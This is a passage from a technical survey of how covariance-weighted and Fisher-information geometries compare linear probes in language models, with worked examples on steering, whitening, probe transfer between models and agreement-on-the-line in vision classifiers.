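There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the causal cosine can predict transfer. It is designed to ignore accidental correlations between concepts, but a transferred probe can succeed because of them. In the four-word example, suppose each activation is a(1, −1) + b(0, 1), where a is 1 for female and 0 for male, and b is 1 for French and 0 for English. The gender probe (1, 0) then gives a score of a, and the language probe (1, 1) gives b. Their causal cosine is 0.

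Now suppose that half the target texts are French, and that 90% of the French texts and 10% of the English ones are about women. The gender probe detects French with an AUROC of 0.90, and its Mahalanobis cosine with the language probe is 0.8. If women are instead equally common in both languages, the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the Mahalanobis cosine to 0. The causal cosine is 0 in both cases because the model and its vocabulary are the same. Any other inner product whose matrix is fixed for the whole model would also give the same cosine in both cases.

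The causal and Mahalanobis cosines would agree on a dataset if its activation covariance S were proportional to C⁻¹. The activations would then vary most in the directions where the unembedding vectors vary least. The finding in *Concepts Whisper* is weak evidence for this, but it concerns concept directions, and Acharya and colleagues didn't analyse the covariance of the activations. Even if S were proportional to C⁻¹ on one dataset, it couldn't be on another whose covariance differed by more than a scale factor.

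The group that proposed the causal inner product has since moved away from a single matrix for a different reason. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that no flat geometry can describe how activations determine outputs. For example, adding a gender direction to an activation may leave the log-odds of "King" over "king" unchanged, but if it also raises the score of an unrelated word such as "friend", both words become less likely. They replace the uniform covariance C with one that weights each token by its current probability, so the matrix changes with the activation. They use it to steer models but do not test whether it predicts probe transfer.

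## The Fisher information metric

In later work, Park and colleagues replace C with a probability-weighted covariance, the Fisher information metric. It measures how much a small change in an activation alters the model's output probabilities.

Computing the Fisher information metric requires only the model and an input, while the Fisher discriminant requires activations with class labels. Relabelling a set of true and false statements by topic would therefore change the discriminant but not the metric.

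### Deriving the metric

Let h be the final activation and u_t the unembedding vector of token t. The softmax function turns the tokens' scores into probabilities:

p_t = exp(hᵀu_t) / Σ_s exp(hᵀu_s).

Fisher information is the average of ggᵀ over the possible outputs, where g is the gradient of log p_t with respect to h. For a softmax, g = u_t − ū, where ū is the mean unembedding vector under the current probabilities. As Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, shows, the metric is therefore

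F(h) = Σ_t p_t (u_t − ū)(u_t − ū)ᵀ.

This is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when we draw tokens with the model's own next-token probabilities at h.

Adding a small displacement δ to an activation h changes the network's output probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change as the average of log(old probability/new probability), weighted by the old probabilities. The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its Taylor expansion around δ = 0 has no linear term. For small δ it is approximately ½δᵀF(h)δ, where F(h) is the Fisher information matrix at h.

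Removing "reine" from the earlier four-word vocabulary leaves three tokens, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0) and "roi" at (1, 1). The activation (−2.08, 0) gives them scores of 0, −2.08 and −2.08, and so probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean unembedding vector is (0.2, 0.1), and F(h) has variances of 0.16 and 0.09 and a covariance of 0.08. For the displacement (0.5, 0), the formula gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.020, and the exact value is 0.022.

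At the activation (0, 0), each token has probability 1/3. F(h) then has variances of 2/9 and a covariance of 1/9, the same as the plain covariance C of the three unembedding vectors. Uniform probabilities give F(h) = C for any vocabulary. The causal inner product is therefore the Fisher metric of a model that gives every token the same probability, which trained models almost never do on ordinary text.

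### Probe directions and earlier layers

F(h) is the matrix to use in the inner product between activation directions, because δ is a displacement in activation space. For probe directions, the matrix is the inverse, F(h)⁻¹, just as it is C⁻¹ under the causal inner product.

The inverse form has a concrete meaning. Suppose we want to raise the score of a probe w by ρ while changing the output as little as possible. Minimising ½δᵀFδ subject to wᵀδ = ρ gives

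δ = ρF⁻¹w / (wᵀF⁻¹w).

The least disruptive displacement that raises the score of probe w by ρ changes the score of a second probe v by ρ · vᵀF⁻¹w / (wᵀF⁻¹w). The term vᵀF⁻¹w in the numerator is the Fisher inner product of the two probes. They have a high Fisher cosine if the least disruptive way to raise one score also raises the other.

Probes usually use activations from earlier layers. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. A small displacement δ at the earlier layer becomes Jδ at the end, so its KL divergence is about ½δᵀJᵀFJδ. The metric at the earlier layer, called the pullback metric, is therefore

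G = JᵀFJ,

and the weight for probe directions there is G⁻¹. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked the approximation on 11 models by making small changes at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. The ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22.

This metric accounts only for an activation's effect on the next token, but an activation can also affect later tokens through attention. The truth probes of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues use activations averaged over a whole response, so anyone applying the metric to them would first have to choose which positions and output probabilities to use.

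### The argument from invariance

Like the Mahalanobis cosine, a Fisher cosine does not depend on the coordinates, because G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹ when every activation h becomes Ah.

Many other metrics on the output probabilities would also give coordinate-free cosines, but Chentsov's theorem gives a reason to choose the Fisher metric. Suppose two interchangeable tokens replace "king" and always share its probability equally. The split adds no information about the activation, so it should not change any lengths or angles. Chentsov proved that the Fisher metric is the only one, up to an overall scale, that stays the same under all such splits.

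The causal inner product fails this test. The two new tokens have the same unembedding vector, which now counts twice in C because every token has equal weight. In F(h), each copy has half the old probability, so F(h) doesn't change. The Fisher metric therefore depends less on arbitrary choices about how a vocabulary divides text into tokens.

However, the theorem doesn't establish whether a comparison of probes should depend on output probabilities. The metric on those probabilities also doesn't take into account what words mean. If "large" and "small" are equally likely, moving probability from "big" to either one counts as the same amount of change.

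### Comparing two fixed probes

The metric changes with the input, so the Fisher cosine between two fixed probes does too. In the three-token example, the gender probe is (1, 0) and the language probe is (1, 1).

| Probabilities of "king", "queen", "roi" | Fisher cosine of the two probes |
|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.82 |

When the model is confident, the metric is close to zero. If "king" has a probability of 0.998 and the other two tokens 0.001 each, the variance of the first coordinate falls from 0.16 to 0.002. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues describe a model that assigns high probability only to "father" and "uncle". The variance along the direction from "father" to "mother" is then almost zero, so the inverse of the covariance is unstable in that direction.

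At earlier layers the metric concentrates in very few directions. *FishBack* measures this with the effective rank of G, which uses the entropy of G's eigenvalues to estimate how many directions contribute substantially. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, the median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 coordinates, it was 3 to 6, but this calculation used only the 50 leading directions. Computing G exactly in the larger models would take thousands of passes through the later layers for every input.

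To get one cosine for two probes, we could average G over a set of inputs and then invert the average. The result depends on which inputs we choose. Picozzi used an average over four reference prompts to find activation changes that shift a model towards true answers or away from sycophancy. The changes were learned from four other prompts and also worked, on average, on eight new ones. They altered the model's predictions on continuations of the reference prompts 3 to 6 times less than Euclidean steering did. This result doesn't show that a few prompts can represent a whole dataset, because the continuations came from the same four prompts used to compute the average.

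Inverting G also requires regularisation, usually by adding a constant α to its diagonal, and the choice of α can change the sign of the cosine. Suppose G is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.0001, and the probes are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their Fisher cosine is −0.98 with no regularisation, 0 with α = 0.01 and 0.96 with α = 1.

Regularising the Fisher matrix by adding a multiple of the identity matrix makes the resulting directions depend on the choice of coordinates again. In Pythia-410M, Picozzi changed the coordinates and recomputed regularised steering directions for 12 prompts. Transforming the added matrix along with everything else gave the original directions to within rounding error. Adding an identity matrix in the new coordinates instead gave a median relative error of 1.23, so the error was typically longer than the original direction.

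In a large model, a regularised Fisher cosine may be close to the Euclidean one. If α is much larger than all but a few eigenvalues of G, then (G + αI)⁻¹ is close to a multiple of the identity except along the eigenvectors of those few. The Fisher and Euclidean cosines of two probes would then be nearly equal unless much of the probes' weight lay along those eigenvectors.

Adding a multiple of S⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the target activations, to G would preserve the invariance. Where G is negligible, the weight for probe directions would then be proportional to S, as in the Mahalanobis cosine. The choice of regulariser could therefore affect the result more than the Fisher metric does.

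### Evidence from steering

The metric is useful in steering, where it converts a probe direction into an activation direction. Dual steering, a method Park and colleagues developed for the final layer, adds a probe w to the mean unembedding vector ū instead of to the activation h. A small displacement δ of h changes ū by F(h)δ, so moving ū along w requires a δ proportional to F(h)⁻¹w. Because F changes as h moves, the method takes many small steps and recomputes F at each one.

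In the three-token example, ū is (P(queen) + P(roi), P(roi)). Suppose "king", "queen" and "roi" start with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and we steer with the gender probe (1, 0). Adding 0.1 times the probe to ū moves 0.1 of probability from "king" to "queen" and leaves "roi" unchanged, giving 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the probe to h instead raises "queen" and "roi" equally, so when "king" has fallen to 0.7, both are at 0.15.

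Park and colleagues prove that, of all final activations with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Dual steering also changes unrelated outputs the least, assuming that the probe score fully determines the probability of the concept and that the concept splits every word pair in the same proportion, so that "mother" is to "father" as "aunt" is to "uncle".

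They tested the method on verb forms and English-to-French translation in the language model Gemma-3-4B, and on colours, shapes and objects in MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text. Both dual and Euclidean steering brought the probability of the target concept close to 1, but dual steering generally disturbed the other outputs less. In one example, the aim was to make the next verb third-person after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Euclidean steering gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, whereas dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering had this advantage even though the first assumption did not hold exactly.

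*FishBack* applies the same idea at earlier layers, using G in place of F. It steered models toward three verb forms (third-person, "-ing" and past tense) until the target form reached a set probability, then measured the KL divergence over all other tokens. The table gives the median ratio of each other method's divergence to FishBack's. The last column is for the same procedure with G replaced by the identity, which isolates the effect of the metric. The results for the two 8B models are from early and middle layers.

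| Model | Five existing steering methods | Same procedure with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.4 to 6.5 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2 to 3.5 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8 to 3.6 | 2.45 |

Much of the gain over some methods therefore came from other parts of the procedure, such as recomputing the probe's effect at each step. At the deepest layers tested in the 8B models, the metric's own contribution was no longer statistically significant. The comparisons also exclude cases where either method failed to reach the target probability.

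These experiments show that the metric works as defined. The steering methods minimise a change in output probabilities, and the researchers tested them by measuring such a change. The concepts were also mostly properties of the next word or of the matching image, which directly affect the output. Success on these concepts is therefore little evidence about probes for truth or deception.

### Geometry shared between models

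Picozzi also used Fisher geometry to compare models. For each of ten language models, he calculated the distance between the next-token distributions for every pair among 200 sentence openings. The distance between distributions p and q is 2 arccos Σ_t √(p_t q_t), the length of the shortest path between them under the Fisher metric. Each distance is between two distributions from the same model, so the models don't need a common vocabulary.

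The models largely agreed on which openings were close together, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for cosine distances between middle-layer activations. High agreement between outputs is expected because all the models learned to predict similar text. This does not imply that they would agree on the Fisher cosine between two directions in their activations.

A second experiment tested whether a classifier transfers between models. Picozzi described each prompt by its Fisher distances to 40 reference prompts, then trained a classifier to identify the prompt's topic from eight options. Its accuracy was 0.72 on new prompts in the same model and 0.66 in other models, compared with 0.125 for random guessing.

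This is transfer between models on the same kind of prompts, not between datasets. The classifier's inputs also describe next-token distributions, which depend strongly on topic. Those inputs would omit any property that is present in the activations but not reflected in the next-token distribution.

### Could the metric predict probe transfer?

A probe can work well by detecting information that barely affects the next token. For example, a model may be almost equally likely to produce a full stop after a true statement and after a false one, even if its activations clearly separate the two. If d is the difference between the class means, its squared length under the Fisher metric, dᵀGd, is then close to zero. The probe's AUROC can still be high because it depends on how large d is relative to the variation within each class.

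Averaging the metric over the target data doesn't solve this problem. In the full four-word example, whether the gender probe could detect French text depended on how gender and language were correlated in the data, and the Mahalanobis cosine reflected this. But under the model's probabilities, the gender and language of the next word are independent at every activation. The Fisher cosine between the two probes is therefore 0 at each one, and it stays 0 if we average the metric over either dataset.

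Directions the model uses may be more stable than those it ignores. If later layers rely on a direction to predict text, it has to mean roughly the same thing in many contexts, or the predictions would get worse. A direction that later layers ignore could change its meaning from one kind of text to another without making the predictions worse. Probes along directions the model uses might therefore transfer better.

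This reply suggests using the size of dᵀGd, or the G-weighted cosine between activation directions, instead of the Fisher cosine between probe directions, because G⁻¹ gives the most weight to directions with the least effect on the output. The G-weighted cosine is noisy, however. The measurements in *FishBack* imply that G has about 6 to 34 effective dimensions in GPT-2 Small by the formula (tr G)²/tr(G²). By the earlier rule for random vectors, the G-weighted cosine between two unrelated directions would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

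The steering and cross-model experiments above don't test the reply, because none of them relates a Fisher length or cosine to transfer AUROC. The general truth direction of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues transferred well but steered poorly. This is only weak evidence against the reply, because they steered with unconverted probe weights. For a better test, researchers could take source probes that are equally accurate on their own data, scale each probe's direction d to the same length under S⁻¹, and check whether those with a larger dᵀGd have higher AUROCs on other datasets.

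## Whitening when probes are fitted or moved between models

"Whitening" can refer to using a covariance matrix to compare finished probes, to fit a new probe, or to align two models' activations so that a probe from one works in the other. Each operation uses the matrix differently, so evidence that whitening helps with one is not evidence about the others.

| Operation | What it changes | How the covariance enters |
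|---|---|---|
| Comparing finished probes | Only the measured similarity | Multiplies by the covariance of the target data |
| Fitting a probe | The probe's weights and scores | Divides by the covariance of the training data |
| Aligning two models | The map that carries a probe to the new model | Multiplies by the square root of one model's covariance and divides by the square root of the other's |

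The Mahalanobis cosine, which tracked transfer AUROC closely in language models, compares probes that have already been fitted. Errors in estimating a small variance barely affect it, but fitting a probe amplifies them. If a direction has a true variance of 0.01 and a small sample puts it at 0.001, the Fisher discriminant's weight along that direction is ten times too large.

### Why a penalty favours high-variance features

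Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, argue that ordinary probes rely too much on high-variance features. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights. Suppose one feature is always 10 or −10 and another is always 1 or −1. To contribute ±1 to the score, the larger feature needs a weight of 0.1 and the smaller one a weight of 1, so their penalties are 0.01 and 1. The penalty therefore favors the larger feature, even though both separate the classes equally well.

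More generally, let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the data's principal axes, and let v₁, v₂, … be the probe's weights after whitening. Then

‖w‖² = v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

If we whiten the data before fitting, the penalty becomes v₁² + v₂² + …, which equals wᵀSw, the variance of the probe's scores. Every direction then incurs the same penalty for the same effect on the scores.

Without a penalty, logistic regression gives the same scores in any coordinates as long as the classes overlap, so whitening makes no difference. But with more coordinates than examples, many probes usually classify the training data perfectly. In that case, as the penalty shrinks to zero, logistic regression approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest ‖w‖ of all probes that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The max-margin classifier favours high-variance features for the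 same reason, and whitening removes this preference too.

Holstege and colleagues illustrate the effect with simulated data. Each example has a label of 1 or −1. A core feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A spurious feature is five times as large, with proportionally more noise, and follows another attribute that matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. The other coordinates are noise.

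With 1,000 training examples and enough noise coordinates, the ordinary classifier uses the spurious feature for most examples and fits the remaining 10% with noise, so it fails on the test data. Whitening gave nearly perfect test accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and still did much better than the ordinary classifier when there were more.

A theorem in the same paper gives the whitened classifier's weights when there are more noise coordinates than examples and both numbers are large. For these data, the core feature moves the score by 0.97 in either direction and the spurious feature moves it by 0.02. Making the spurious feature larger would not change this, because its weight would shrink to match. But this limit overstates the gap between the features when there are only 1,000 examples. With 2,000 noise coordinates, an intermediate formula in the proof gives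 contributions of about 0.64 for the core feature and 0.28 for the spurious one.

### Results on images and text

Each benchmark in the paper contains a misleading attribute. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, hair colour correlates with gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions often contain words such as "not".

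Holstege and colleagues fitted penalised logistic regression to the final-layer activations of networks trained on each task. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the probe's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and attribute. On Waterbirds, whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing. Standardisation, which only divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, lowered it by about 10 points, leaving it 23.6 points below whitening. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but its effect on MultiNLI was not significant.

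On MultiNLI, whitening shifted the probe towards lower-variance directions, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may require them. Whitening doesn't depend on which features are spurious, so it helps only when the spurious ones have high variance.

Adding whitening to three existing methods for reducing reliance on spurious features improved two of them on Waterbirds. Most other differences from no preprocessing were not significant, and one method lost 0.8 points on MultiNLI. The existing methods had often already moved the probe away from high-variance directions, which left less for whitening to correct.

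### The cost of small eigenvalues

Whitening makes sampling error in low-variance directions as important as error in high-variance ones. Suppose we know the within-class covariance exactly and use it to whiten k coordinates, so that each has variance 1 within a class. We then estimate the difference of means from n examples, half in each class. The estimate for each coordinate has an error with variance 4/n, and together these errors add about 4k/n to the variance of the probe's scores. The SNR falls from its maximum, z_max, to about

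z_max² / √(z_max² + 4k/n).

For k = 4,096 and z_max = 3, the best probe has an AUROC of 0.98. A probe fitted on 300 examples would have only 0.79, and one fitted on 3,000 would have 0.95. Without whitening, low-variance coordinates harm the probe much less because their means have small sampling errors, so they get small weights, which multiply small values.

In practice we also have to estimate the covariance, which is hardest when the numbers of coordinates and examples are nearly equal. Some sample variances are then close to zero, and dividing by them produces very large weights. With 1,000 examples and 1,010 noise coordinates in the simulation above, the theorem implies that the noise coordinates add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.99 to new scores, as large as the core feature's contribution. Accuracy would be about 84%.

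Holstege and colleagues found that plain whitening did poorly when the number of training examples equaled the number of coordinates. For their main results they used nonlinear shrinkage, which keeps the principal axes but corrects each estimated variance separately. This made no significant difference on the benchmarks, which is unsurprising because even the smallest had more than twice as many training examples as coordinates.

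### Shrinkage when a probe moves between models

Probes for language models are often fitted on far fewer examples. Alpman and Altun fitted probes on 108 to 300 labelled prompts, with activations of 2,560 to 4,096 coordinates, and moved them between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, giving 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran both models on the same 600 unlabelled sentences, used Procrustes alignment to fit a rotation between the activations, and applied that rotation to the probe. This method needs no labels from the target model.

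To vary how strongly a probe depends on the covariance, they replaced the pooled covariance P with

P_γ = (1 − γ)P + γτI,

where τ is the average variance per coordinate, and used the probe w = P_γ⁻¹d. With γ near 0, this is close to a Fisher discriminant. With γ = 1, it is the difference-of-means probe. The table gives median AUROCs for the 12 pairs among the first four models.

| Task | Moved probe, γ = 0.001 | Moved probe, γ = 1 | Target model's own probe, γ = 0.001 | Target model's own probe, γ = 1 |
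|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.940 | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.980 |
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.866 | 0.970 | 0.916 | 0.976 |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| Hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.608 | 0.776 | 0.736 | 0.787 |

The moved probes improved on every task as γ increased. In the 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo, the difference-of-means probe again transferred best on all four tasks.

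Estimation noise explains part of this, since shrinkage also helped probes that stayed in one model. But on TruthfulQA, a probe trained and tested in the same model did best at γ = 0.9, with an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.873 at γ = 1. The moved probe scored 0.813 at γ = 0.9 and 0.824 at γ = 1, so the covariance information that was useful within one model did not help after the move.

More training data can make transfer worse. With γ fixed at 0.1 on TruthfulQA, increasing the training set from 30 to 300 examples raised the AUROC within a model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it across models from 0.72 to 0.62. Noise alone would not explain the drop, because more data reduces noise. Alpman and Altun conclude that the larger training set let the probe use directions specific to the source model.

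High-variance directions are also more similar across models. For each principal axis of the source model's within-class covariance, the researchers projected the source activations onto the axis and the target activations onto the rotated axis, then correlated the two sets of projections. The correlations were stronger for high-variance axes in all 120 combinations of model pair and task. An inverse covariance therefore shifts a probe's weight away from the axes that the models share most.

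Choosing a penalty by cross-validation in the source model usually gives too little regularisation for transfer, because it selects the penalty that works best in that model. Logistic-regression probes tuned this way had an AUROC of 0.91 on XSTest after transfer, compared with 0.97 for difference-of-means probes.

### Low cosines and false alarms

On MATH-500, the moved difference-of-means probe and the target model's own probe had a Euclidean cosine of only about 0.13. Yet the moved probe scored an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.787 for the target's own probe, so it kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC. If activations varied equally in every direction, a cosine of 0.13 would have reduced the AUROC to about 0.54. Noisy estimates don't account for such a low cosine, because difference-of-means probes trained on separate halves of the MATH-500 data had a cosine of 0.78. The test set has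 only 108 problems, so the 95% figure is uncertain, but the gap between 0.54 and 0.776 is large.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so Alpman and Altun also measured false alarms on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. They set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on half of the safe prompts and tested it on the other half, over 100 random splits. Any probe would average about 5% false alarms in this test because the two halves come from the same data, so the more informative comparison is how many unsafe prompts each probe catches at that rate.

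| Probe | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, trained on the target model | 86.0% |
| Difference of means, moved | 81.1% |
| Logistic regression, moved | 50.7% |

When the threshold was set on harmless prompts from a different dataset, the moved difference-of-means probe raised false alarms on 31% of safe prompts. The target model's own probe raised them on 27%, so most of the false alarms came from the change of dataset rather than the change of model.

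### Whitening before alignment

In theory, whitening should help to align models. If one model's activations are an invertible linear function of another's, whitening both leaves them differing only by a rotation, Q. A probe w from model A then becomes

S_B^(−1/2) Q S_A^(1/2) w

in model B, with exactly the same scores apart from a constant. A rotation fitted to the raw activations generally cannot achieve this.

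Whitening aligned the sentences better but made the probes transfer worse. Across all 30 pairs, it raised the average cosine between mapped and actual activations on held-out sentences from 0.60 to 0.68. But the median AUROC of the moved difference-of-means probes, averaged over the four tasks, fell from 0.88 to 0.85. The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, from 0.81 to 0.75.

The quality of the sentence alignment depends mostly on high-variance directions, while a probe may depend on other directions. In the reference sentences, the top quarter of the principal axes held 97% of the variance. The remaining axes held 40% of the MATH-500 probe's squared length and 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's. When we fit a rotation to whitened activations, these remaining axes count as much as the top quarter, even though they are poorly estimated, and the factor S_B^(−1/2) then amplifies the errors along them.

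Measurements of the moved probes are consistent with this. After a plain rotation, their average cosine with the target model's own probes was 0.28 and their average SNR was 2.05. After a whitened rotation, these were 0.05 and 1.35. In that analysis, Alpman and Altun used a different method to choose the constant added to the covariance, and the AUROC with whitening was 0.80 instead of 0.85, so whitened alignment is evidently sensitive to this choice.

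Six hundred sentences are too few to estimate a covariance over thousands of coordinates, so the failure might disappear with more data. The experiments with 20,000 sentences included ridge regression, a penalised linear map, but not whitened alignment. Ridge regression again aligned the sentences better than a rotation (0.80 against 0.65) but transferred probes worse (0.870 against 0.891). Better reference text helped more than a more flexible map did, with up to 600 unlabelled examples resembling the target task raising the rotation's average AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90.

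### Whitened relative representations

Another way to connect models is to describe each activation by its similarities to a shared set of reference inputs, called anchors. A classifier trained on one model's list of similarities can then run on another's. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the usual cosine with

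(x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(a − m),

where x is an activation, a is the anchor's activation, and m is the mean. The inverse covariance is the correct weight here because x − m and a − m are displacements. For stability, Svendsen and colleagues shrink S by 15% towards equal variances, so the similarity still depends slightly on the coordinates.

The method also learns the anchors, each of which is a weighted average of many examples. The combination worked much better than cosines with random anchors. When a sentiment classifier trained on a German model was applied to a French one, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 67 to 92. Another test used a sentence's list of similarities in one small language model to find the same sentence among another model's lists. The correct sentence came first at most 10% of the time with the old method and at least 81% with the new one.

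Whitening alone did not produce these gains. With random anchors, it often gave lower classification accuracy than the cosine, which Svendsen and colleagues attribute to noise. Averaging many examples to form an anchor reduces its noise, so whitening has less to amplify. The comparison with the cosine is not entirely even, because the learning procedure spaces the anchors out in whitened coordinates.

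### Detection and steering

Difference-of-means probes were much worse than covariance-adjusted ones in a study by Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They tested the directions

w = (P + λI)⁻¹d

for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with λ from τ/1,000 to 1,000τ. Setting λ = τ gives the same direction as γ = ½ in the formula of Alpman and Altun. Detection was best near this value, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored only 0.60 to 0.89.

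Steering worked best with directions much closer to the difference of means, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. To compare directions, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted their strengths so that they all changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ then had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This agrees with Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns.

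Exactly which direction is best for steering is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference of means by 27% to 56%, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering test used the same texts.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved steering directions and probes between models, using maps fitted by ridge regression on 12,800 neutral texts. They moved steering directions with the map from source to target, and probes with the transpose of the map from target to source. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, which implies AUROCs of roughly 0.87 to 0.94. Alpman and Altun's moved probes kept only about 56% on TruthfulQA at γ = ½, with AUROC falling from 0.93 to 0.74.

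The two studies differ in alignment method, layers and prompts, and no experiment isolates the cause of this gap. The amount of data probably explains part of it, because Sadeghi and Becker used 21 times as many texts for alignment and had more labelled examples for fitting. Their result shows that moderate covariance adjustment can still work when a probe is moved between models.

### Where the signal and the noise lie

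Whether whitening improves transfer depends on which part of the class difference remains in the target. Suppose the source class means differ by (3, 1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, with variances of 9 and 0.25. The difference-of-means probe is then (3, 1), and the Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 12). The table gives the AUROCs of both probes on the source and on two possible targets with the same covariance.

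| Class difference | Difference of means | Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the source | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| (0, 1), only the low-variance part remains | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| (3, 0), only the high-variance part remains | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Waterbirds resembles the second row, because the background is a high-variance feature that stops being informative for the worst group. Moving a probe between models is closer to the third row, because the models are most similar along high-variance directions. We cannot determine which case applies from the source data alone, because the first row is the same in both.

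These AUROCs assume that we know the means and covariances exactly. With few examples per coordinate, estimation noise lowers the Fisher discriminant's AUROC much more than the difference-of-means probe's, so whitening can give a lower AUROC than not whitening even in the second row.

When the main worry is one large confounding feature, such as text length, we can remove only the within-class principal axis with the highest variance and then take the difference of means. This is less risky than full whitening and adds little noise, because it doesn't invert any small eigenvalues. In the example, it gives the probe (0, 1), which has an AUROC of 0.92 in the second row, slightly better than the Fisher discriminant. In the third row, the probe's AUROC is 0.5 because the removed axis is the one that carries the signal.

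## Evidence from vision models

Research on image classifiers has produced a way to forecast accuracy on new, unlabelled data from how often two classifiers give the same answer. A covariance-weighted cosine helps explain when this forecast works. The Mahalanobis cosine can't forecast accuracy without labels, because its reference probe needs labels from the target data.

### Agreement-on-the-line

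In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that plotting many image classifiers' accuracies on shifted target data against their accuracies on source data gives points close to a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a similar pattern for agreement, the share of images on which two classifiers predict the same class. When accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same line. Researchers can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a classifier's target accuracy from its source accuracy. This requires labels only for the source data.

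Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, explain the pattern for linear classifiers. They assume two equally common, normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance P. A classifier w then has accuracy Φ(x), where

x = wᵀμ / √(wᵀPw)

is half its SNR. If a shift multiplies the class means by α and the standard deviations by γ, it multiplies every x by m = α/γ. On a plot of Φ⁻¹(accuracy), all linear classifiers therefore lie on one line through the origin, with slope m.

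The agreement of two classifiers depends on x₁, x₂ and

ρ = w₁ᵀPw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀPw₁) · √(w₂ᵀPw₂)),

the correlation between their scores within a class. This has the form of the Mahalanobis cosine, but its weight is the pooled covariance, whereas the near-linear law of Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte requires the total covariance. With the total covariance, the cosine would be (ρ + x₁x₂)/√((1 + x₁²)(1 + x₂²)). The two classifiers also both come from the source data, so neither is a reference probe for the target.

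In a numerical search, Baek and colleagues found that agreement stays near the accuracy line only for a limited range of ρ, which narrows and moves towards 0 as the shift grows. Suppose two classifiers each have 84% accuracy on the source and a shift halves x, so that their target accuracy is 69%. The table shows the estimate from a line through the origin and their agreement rates.

| ρ | Agreement on source | Agreement on target | Estimated target accuracy |
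|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 57% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 64% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 82% | 78% |

If the two classifiers' scores are too strongly correlated, they still agree after the shift even where both are wrong, so the estimate is too high.

Baek and colleagues predict ρ by treating a trained classifier as a mixture of the best classifier and a random direction. If every direction has equal variance, the random parts of two classifiers are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, and ρ usually falls in the right range unless the shift is large. If a few directions hold most of the variance, ρ varies widely between pairs of classifiers, and agreement can no longer be relied on to lie on the line.

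They tested this with linear probes on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 19 kinds of image corruption. Under fog, R² was 0.99 for both accuracy and agreement. Under Gaussian noise, it was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. Six corruptions had a notable gap like this, and in those the variance was concentrated in fewer directions. The activations behind the truth probes of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues also vary mostly along a few directions, so agreement may be a poor guide for such probes.

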